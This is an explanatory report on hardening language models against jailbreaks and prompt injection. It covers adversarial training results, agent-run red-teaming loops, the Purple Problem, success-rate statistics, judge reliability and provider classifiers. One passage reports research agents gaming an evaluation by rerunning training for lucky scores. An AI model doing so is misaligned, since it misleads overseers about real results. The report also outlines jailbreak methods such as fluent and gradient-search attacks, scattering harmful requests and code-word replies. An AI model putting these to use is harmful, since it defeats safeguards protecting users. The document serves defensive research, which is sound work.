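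The researchers created varied conversations and used automated attackers to write many thousands of injections that worked. To get correct answers, they ran the model again with a warning not to reveal private information. They used the replies that resisted the injection and still did what the user had asked for supervised fine-tuning, and they also trained the model with reinforcement learning. A hosted customer could use a similar method by generating good answers under very strict standing instructions, then training the model on those answers paired with its usual instructions.

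The researchers then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5. TAP and the actor-critic attack produce fluent text, while beam search produces strings of almost random tokens. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool.

| New attack | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
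| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) still succeeded almost every time in the calendar scenario. Gemini and R2D2 both resisted nonsensical strings much better than fluent text. For R2D2, the obvious explanation was that its training had included only nonsensical strings. But Google DeepMind had trained Gemini on fluent attacks generated with TAP and the actor-critic attack, so including fluent attacks in training was not enough to stop new ones.

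Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on these attacks alone. A company that only replayed the attacks from its previous round could overestimate its own model's robustness in the same way.

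The comparison is between two generations of Gemini, so it does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made it more vulnerable to fluent attacks. If so, the training may have helped more than the table suggests. They report no noticeable loss of ability, and the model matched other leading models on a public chat leaderboard, although a small decline might not show up there.

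Adding a warning to the prompt protected against TAP's calendar attack better than training did. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 had an ASR of 10.8%, even when TAP adapted to the warning, and Gemini 2.5 had an ASR of 6.2%. The warning would be hard to use in products where people sometimes want the model to share private information.

### Agents that run the loop

In 2026, researchers began to use AI agents to run the whole loop of attack and training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an Anthropic-supported agent that starts from a single example of a failure. It proposes kinds of prompt that might cause the same failure, writes 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts for each, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Ten rounds produced about 55 kinds of prompt. The agent then fine-tuned the model up to 30 times, adjusting the settings and the mix of harmful,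 harmless and general examples. It aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on ability tests, and as few needless refusals as possible.

Zhang and colleagues report that A3 significantly reduced one of the failures, compliance with nesting jailbreaks, in Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, an open-weight model. Nesting jailbreaks combine several simple disguises. They also tried a simpler method that generated ten times as many prompts as needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst replies and trained once on corrected answers. With this method, the failure rate was 19% on prompts like those in training and 12.7% on kinds of prompt held out of training. The rates of needless refusal were 8.3% and 0.9%, respectively. The held-out kinds were supposed to be harder, but the lower rates on them may be due to chance, since A3 held out only five or six kinds, about 10% of the total.

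Settings that work for one model can badly damage another. When Zhang and colleagues used their Qwen settings to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by making 85% of the training data general examples, but the failure rate then fell by only a little over 2%.

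*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later Anthropic-supported project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents more freedom. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, including jailbreaks. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run would cost about $960, excluding the machines used for training. For jailbreaks, the agents trained Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, and tested it against optimised suffixes, role play and rewritten requests. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements against these attacks, so a method that failed to improve resistance to any one of them scored zero.

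The best method for each failure also beat the original model on a held-out test. For jailbreaks, that test used a different family of attack. Optimising against a single test did not generalise. On jailbreaks, the agents switched from supervised to preference tuning once preference tuning scored better. They also edited the model's weights directly to change how readily it refused, which customers of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot do.

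The methods for five of the failures, including jailbreaks, passed the ability checks even though accuracy at following precise instructions fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score. A company could do this by accident if it trained with several seeds and kept the copy with the best test result.

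In one of their experiments, the agent could only write training data, which is close to a hosted customer's position. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of about 2,400 examples brought the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers all ten failures, so it does not measure jailbreak resistance separately.

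In November 2026, Skye and Eam asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to restore refusals in a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to remove them (*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, 2026). Over 12 hours, Sol wrote training examples, fine-tuned Gemma on them and tested the result on 338 questions. It trained each new version from the same altered model, so any improvement had to come from better examples or settings rather than accumulated training. One example showed the model refusing to tell a client that a repair was finished when it hadn't been started, and a matching example showed it helping to write an honest update.

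The agent's score rewarded avoiding harmful help and needless refusals, giving good reasons, and offering permitted help. Skye and Eam also set limits that no score could override. For example, a version was ineligible if its refusal rate on harmless questions was more than 5 percentage points above the altered model's. The winning version used 1,098 different conversations, some of them repeated. Skye and Eam then tested it on 337 questions the agent had not used. Another OpenAI model graded each answer three times.

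| Share of judgments | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmless question refused | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The retrained model gave harmful help less often than Google's own release, but it exceeded the 5-point limit on needless refusals that it had met during development. Using the same 338 questions to choose among dozens of versions may have favoured one that happened to do well on them. The held-out set contained only 116 harmless questions, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. Enforcing a 5-point limit would require several hundred harmless questions.

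Both sets of questions came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, a collection of forbidden requests. Skye and Eam report no attacks optimised against the retrained model. The experiment shows that an agent can restore refusals with about a thousand examples, but the Gemini results give reason to expect that fresh attacks would succeed more often.

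## Testing the result against filters and newer models

Before testing, a company should write down the results it would accept. For the homework tutor, these might be a maximum ASR for each dangerous subject, a maximum refusal rate on harmless questions and a limit on added delay. A good result means more if the attacks were hard. The table lists four kinds of test for a tutor trained on role-play attacks.

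| Test | Example | What a pass allows the company to claim |
|---|---|---|
| New requests with a trained attack | A role-play story from the training file, around a request that was not in it | The model has not just memorised a list of requests |
| New attacks of a trained family | A role-play story that the file did not contain | The model resists role-play attacks in unfamiliar wordings |
| Untrained families | Encoded text, another language, a harmful question reframed as a social problem | The training carries over to the families in the test |
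| Adaptive attacks | An attacker who revises each prompt after reading this model's replies | This attacker failed, with this access and this number of attempts |

A model's performance on one jailbreak test doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. For example, the Llama 2 model trained on WildJailbreak did much worse on jailbreaks that people had shared online than on new attacks made in the same way as its training data.

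The tests usually get harder down the table, but an adaptive attack can be easy to resist if the model was trained against the same method. R2D2, for example, was trained against gradient-search attacks and resisted new ones far better than it resisted TAP. A company should therefore test with at least one adaptive attack that was not used in training.

### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) give the clearest demonstration that adaptive tests matter in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They tried to stop three open-weight models from writing the harmless word "purple". A program can check this rule perfectly, so a failure cannot be due to a vague policy or a bad judge.

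The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 of them for testing. They used preference tuning to make each model favour answers without the word. Then they attacked the tuned models, using gradient search to find suffixes that make a model start its reply with "Purple". They added some of these suffixes to half of the training questions and trained the models again.

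The first test used ten suffixes that the models had not seen in training. These had been optimised against the models before adversarial training. The last test repeated the search on the finished models. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model avoided the word.

| Test | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, original model | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
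| Ordinary questions, after preference tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Suffixes, after preference tuning | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Unseen suffixes, after adversarial training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Suffixes optimised afresh, after adversarial training | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

A company that tested only on the unseen suffixes would have reported a perfect defence. But those suffixes came from the same process as the ones in training, so they tested only new attacks of a type the model had already trained on. In one case, Llama-IT, adversarial training made the attacker's search harder, increasing the suffix length it needed from 100 to 300 tokens and the number of steps from about 500 to 2,300. But a search took only about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and training on more data delayed the failure without preventing it.

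Llama-2-chat failed only when the prompt template was missing. The template is the fixed text that chat software puts around each message to mark where the user's words end and the model's reply should begin. With the template in place, Kim and colleagues could not make the adversarially trained model write "purple", although it produced odd capitalisations such as "PUrPlE", which their rule did not count. The 7.7% figure comes from running the search without the template. The model's resistance apparently depended on the format used for its training examples.

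Users of a hosted model normally cannot remove the template, because the provider adds it. But the tutoring company can change other parts of the context, such as its standing instructions, so it should run the adaptive test in exactly the format its pupils will use.

Adversarial training also seems to have weakened the models against a different kind of attack. When the researchers asked the questions in French and checked the answers for the French word "violet", Vicuna avoided it 99.6% of the time after preference tuning but only 24.6% after adversarial training. Llama-IT fell from 98.2% to 68.1%, and Llama-2-chat from 98.6% to 73.3%. Part of the drop may come from model selection, because the researchers chose the preference-tuned versions partly for their performance in French and the adversarially trained ones for their performance in English. Even so, a company that adds one kind of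 attack to its training file should retest the others.

The attackers in this study could read the model's weights, which a pupil using a hosted tutor cannot do. Attacks such as PAIR and TAP need only the model's replies, so they are the natural choice for a hosted model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

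Passing a jailbreak test is weaker evidence of robustness when the attacker is less skilled. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds as many jailbreaks in its filters as all its bug-bounty participants combined. A tutoring company that tries PAIR for an afternoon has tested its model against a much weaker attacker.

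### What a clean result can rule out

If none of n independent trials succeeds, the highest true success rate u that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 50 trials, u is 5.8%. Lowering u to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 attempts on each of 50 requests do not count as 1,000 independent trials. It is safer to use the number of requests as n.

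When a few attacks do succeed, the familiar "plus or minus" formula works badly. For three successes in 100 trials, it gives a range from −0.3% to 6.3%, and a negative success rate is impossible. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval for rates near 0 or 1. With p as the measured rate and z = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

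For the same three successes, this gives a range from 1.0% to 8.5%.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Chance per attempt | Within 20 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

Together, the two formulas show that a small test proves little. If a company tries each of 50 attacks once and they all fail, it still cannot rule out a success rate of 5.8% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 70% of the time, if every request were equally vulnerable.

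However, some requests are more vulnerable than others. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, in which case trying each request 100 times would still break only 1% of them. The company therefore has to measure the effect of repeated attempts on its own model.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2-7B on 50 plain harmful requests. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted a success. They then sent each request 100 times, with no jailbreak and an ordinary randomness setting. Their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing when an attacker repeats the request, even without a jailbreak.

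The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and a science-fiction template on 32%. When they cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the template five attempts, rewriting succeeded on 16% and the template on 66%. A company comparing two defences should therefore report the attack success rate at several attempt limits.

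### Checking the judge by hand

Judges disagree partly because they use different criteria. A search for refusal phrases counts any answer without one as a successful attack, while other judges assess whether the answer would help someone do harm. In the same study, attacks translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong had an ASR of 96.0% according to a phrase search and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

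Even judges that look for the same thing make mistakes, and these add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successful jailbreaks, then by the formula above, a model that always refuses will appear broken on 18% of requests after 20 attempts each. This matters most for a hardened model, because nearly all its answers are refusals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how unreliable automated judges can be. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models, kept the answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. Combining the judges did not solve this, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

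Earlier checks of judges were much more favourable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with expert labels 88% of the time and that several open judges agreed about 80% of the time. The 2026 audit did not include GPT-4, and it examined only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Judges may still be useful across all answers, but the audit's results mean that a company should not trust the small set of flagged answers that makes up its ASR.

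Judges can also miss harmful answers. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts. Most were cases where the judge's five votes had split or where it had abstained. The person found 494 successful attacks and the automated grading found 402, with 342 in both counts, so the automated figure was too low, at least on these difficult cases. Even on a sample where the judge's votes had been unanimous, its verdicts matched the person's only 79% of the time.

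A hand check of the judge should cover both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose the tutoring company collects 1,000 answers and its judge flags 30. Staff should read all 30 plus a random sample of the rest, mixed together so that nobody knows the judge's verdicts. If they confirm 18 of the flagged answers and find two harmful ones among 200 unflagged answers, the best estimate is 18 + 970 × 2/200, or about 28 harmful answers. This is close to the judge's 30 only because its 12 false alarms happen to roughly offset the estimated 10 harmful answers it missed. With a sample this small, the number of missed answers could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35, so the company should read more answers before it relies on the estimate.

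Three readers with a majority vote are better than one, and they need a written standard for what counts as harmful. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. In their bomb experiment, Wang and colleagues required accurate technical detail. Either standard is defensible, but a company that switches standards between rounds will not know whether its model has improved.

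### Training a filter on the same attacks

A company that has collected attacks for a training file could use them to train a filter instead. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the defender has seen very few attacks. It covered six kinds of jailbreak, including encoded text, repeated rewriting and conversations that build gradually to a harmful request.

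A language model used one successful example of each kind of attack to generate 1,000 similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained Llama Guard 2, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to tell these attacks from ordinary messages. They used it to screen prompts before they reached GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

The ASR fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same six kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as those with a different code or fictional setting. Averaged over both sets of attacks, the ASR was 12% when the researchers trained the filter only on copies of the original examples and about 1.3% when they used the full 1,000 generated examples per kind.

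The filter refused slightly more ordinary messages from WildChat than before. Peng and colleagues note that the increase may be larger on other ordinary messages, because the training data also included harmless messages from WildChat. They did not fine-tune the protected models on the same attacks, so we can't tell from the study whether the data is better used to train a filter or to fine-tune those models. A filter has the advantage of leaving the protected model's weights unchanged, so it cannot make the model worse at maths or change how it answers the messages that get through.

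The altered attacks were new variants from attack families used in training. The study did not test families absent from training or attackers who adapted to the trained filter. The Purple Problem gives reason for caution here too. It describes a defence that stopped every suffix attack on Llama-IT by blocking improbable-looking prompts, but stopped none once the researchers padded the prompts with ordinary prose.

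Filters that read the answer avoid some of this trouble because they check for the output the company wants to prevent. A program that searches each answer for "purple" solves the Purple Problem completely. For real harms, a filter works only as well as its definition of harm. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's judge as a filter on Llama-2-chat's answers to ordinary reading questions, it rejected 64.3% of them. Filters that wait for a complete answer also add delay, since the user sees nothing until the check is over.

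### The provider's own filters

Providers can build filters that customers cannot. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models trained on synthetic examples of what a written set of rules permits and forbids. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this version added 23.7% to computing costs and that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful questions.

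Attackers got past the early classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a long document, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together as the model writes. They then reduced the compute required by having a lighter classifier screen all conversations and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final system, the first screen is a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces those activations anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier.

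Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, first row = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
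| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one flaw, which took 30 hours to find. No one found an attack that worked on all eight questions. No published experiment with a customer's fine-tuned model comes close to this amount of adaptive testing. Still, a single flaw is limited evidence that the final system is more secure than the one in the first row. If it were no better, the attackers would have had about a 15% chance of finding so few flaws in 198,000 attempts. The fall in cost is beyond doubt. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage system that lacked the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

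The refusal rate of one request in 2,000 was measured on ordinary traffic, so it isn't directly comparable to the 22% in the past-tense experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came from a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The classifiers also cover only a few catastrophic subjects. They would not stop a pupil from extracting instructions for self-harm or hacking, so the tutoring company would still need its own defence for those.

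A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks even when the classifier is sound. A company should send its test prompts through the same application and account type as its users, instead of assuming that a documented filter is running.

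Providers are still adding to these systems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude assesses each conversation just after replying. With 1% false alarms, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. It runs too late to stop the reply, but it can find attacks for the next round of training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

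### Comparing the candidates

The remaining alternative is to use a newer model that customers cannot fine-tune. No published test seems to compare a customer's hardened model with a current flagship on the same attacks. The closest is the bomb experiment, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, after training on thousands of attacks, did only about as well on the reframed question as Claude 3 Opus did without customer training.

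Some newer models resist jailbreaks very well but refuse many harmless requests, as Qwen3.5-27B did in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues. The company can influence this over-refusal only through its standing instructions.

The company should test the original model, the hardened model, the original with a filter trained on the same attacks, and the newer model with whatever filters its provider runs. Each should get the same fixed prompts and harmless requests. Adaptive attacks should start afresh on each candidate, with the same number of attempts, because reusing prompts optimised against the hardened model would make the others look more resistant than they are.

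The two systems' refusal rates need to match too. Most filters have an adjustable threshold, so the company can set the filtered system to refuse the same share of harmless requests as the hardened model and then compare the ASRs. It should also compare the results request by request. Suppose eight of 100 requests break only the hardened model and two break only the filtered one. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the company would need to test more requests before choosing.

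The published figures below come from different attacks and different harmless requests, so they show what each option has achieved and cannot rank them.

| Option | Robustness | Harmless requests refused | Delay and running cost | When the base model retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened GPT-3.5 Turbo, past-tense attack, 5% share | ASR from 74% to 0% on the trained attack | From 3% to 22% of benchmark requests | No extra step per request | The company must train again |
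| Filter trained on a few attacks | ASR down over 240-fold on trained attacks, over 15-fold on variants | Slight rise on ordinary messages | An 8-billion-parameter model reads each prompt first | The company keeps the filter and retests it |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | One high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real traffic | Second classifier reads about 5.5% of traffic | Anthropic maintains them |
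| Newer model, with Qwen3.5-27B as the example | ASR under 0.1% on one set of jailbreaks | 31.1% of jailbreak-style requests | No training cost, but a different price and speed | The company switches and retests |

These options can be combined. If 10% of attacks get past the hardened model and a filter misses 10% of attacks, the combined ASR would be 1% if the failures were independent, but 10% if the filter missed the same attacks as the model. A filter trained on the same file as the model could easily have the same gaps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason the probe and classifier worked well together. A company without access to activations may do best to pair a model trained on prompts with a filter that checks answers. Refusals of harmless requests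 also add up across the model and filter, so the combination needs its own refusal test.

The choice may depend on upkeep, because the company loses its hardening when the provider retires the base model. Before training a replacement, the company should run all four tests on the new model without fine-tuning, since it may already meet the targets. If it does not, the company must pay for training again, check new answers, and repeat the adaptive attacks and the hand-reading. The provider can't retire a filter that runs on the company's own machines, but the filter can become outdated, as the jailbreak detector trained by Piet and colleagues did within nine months.
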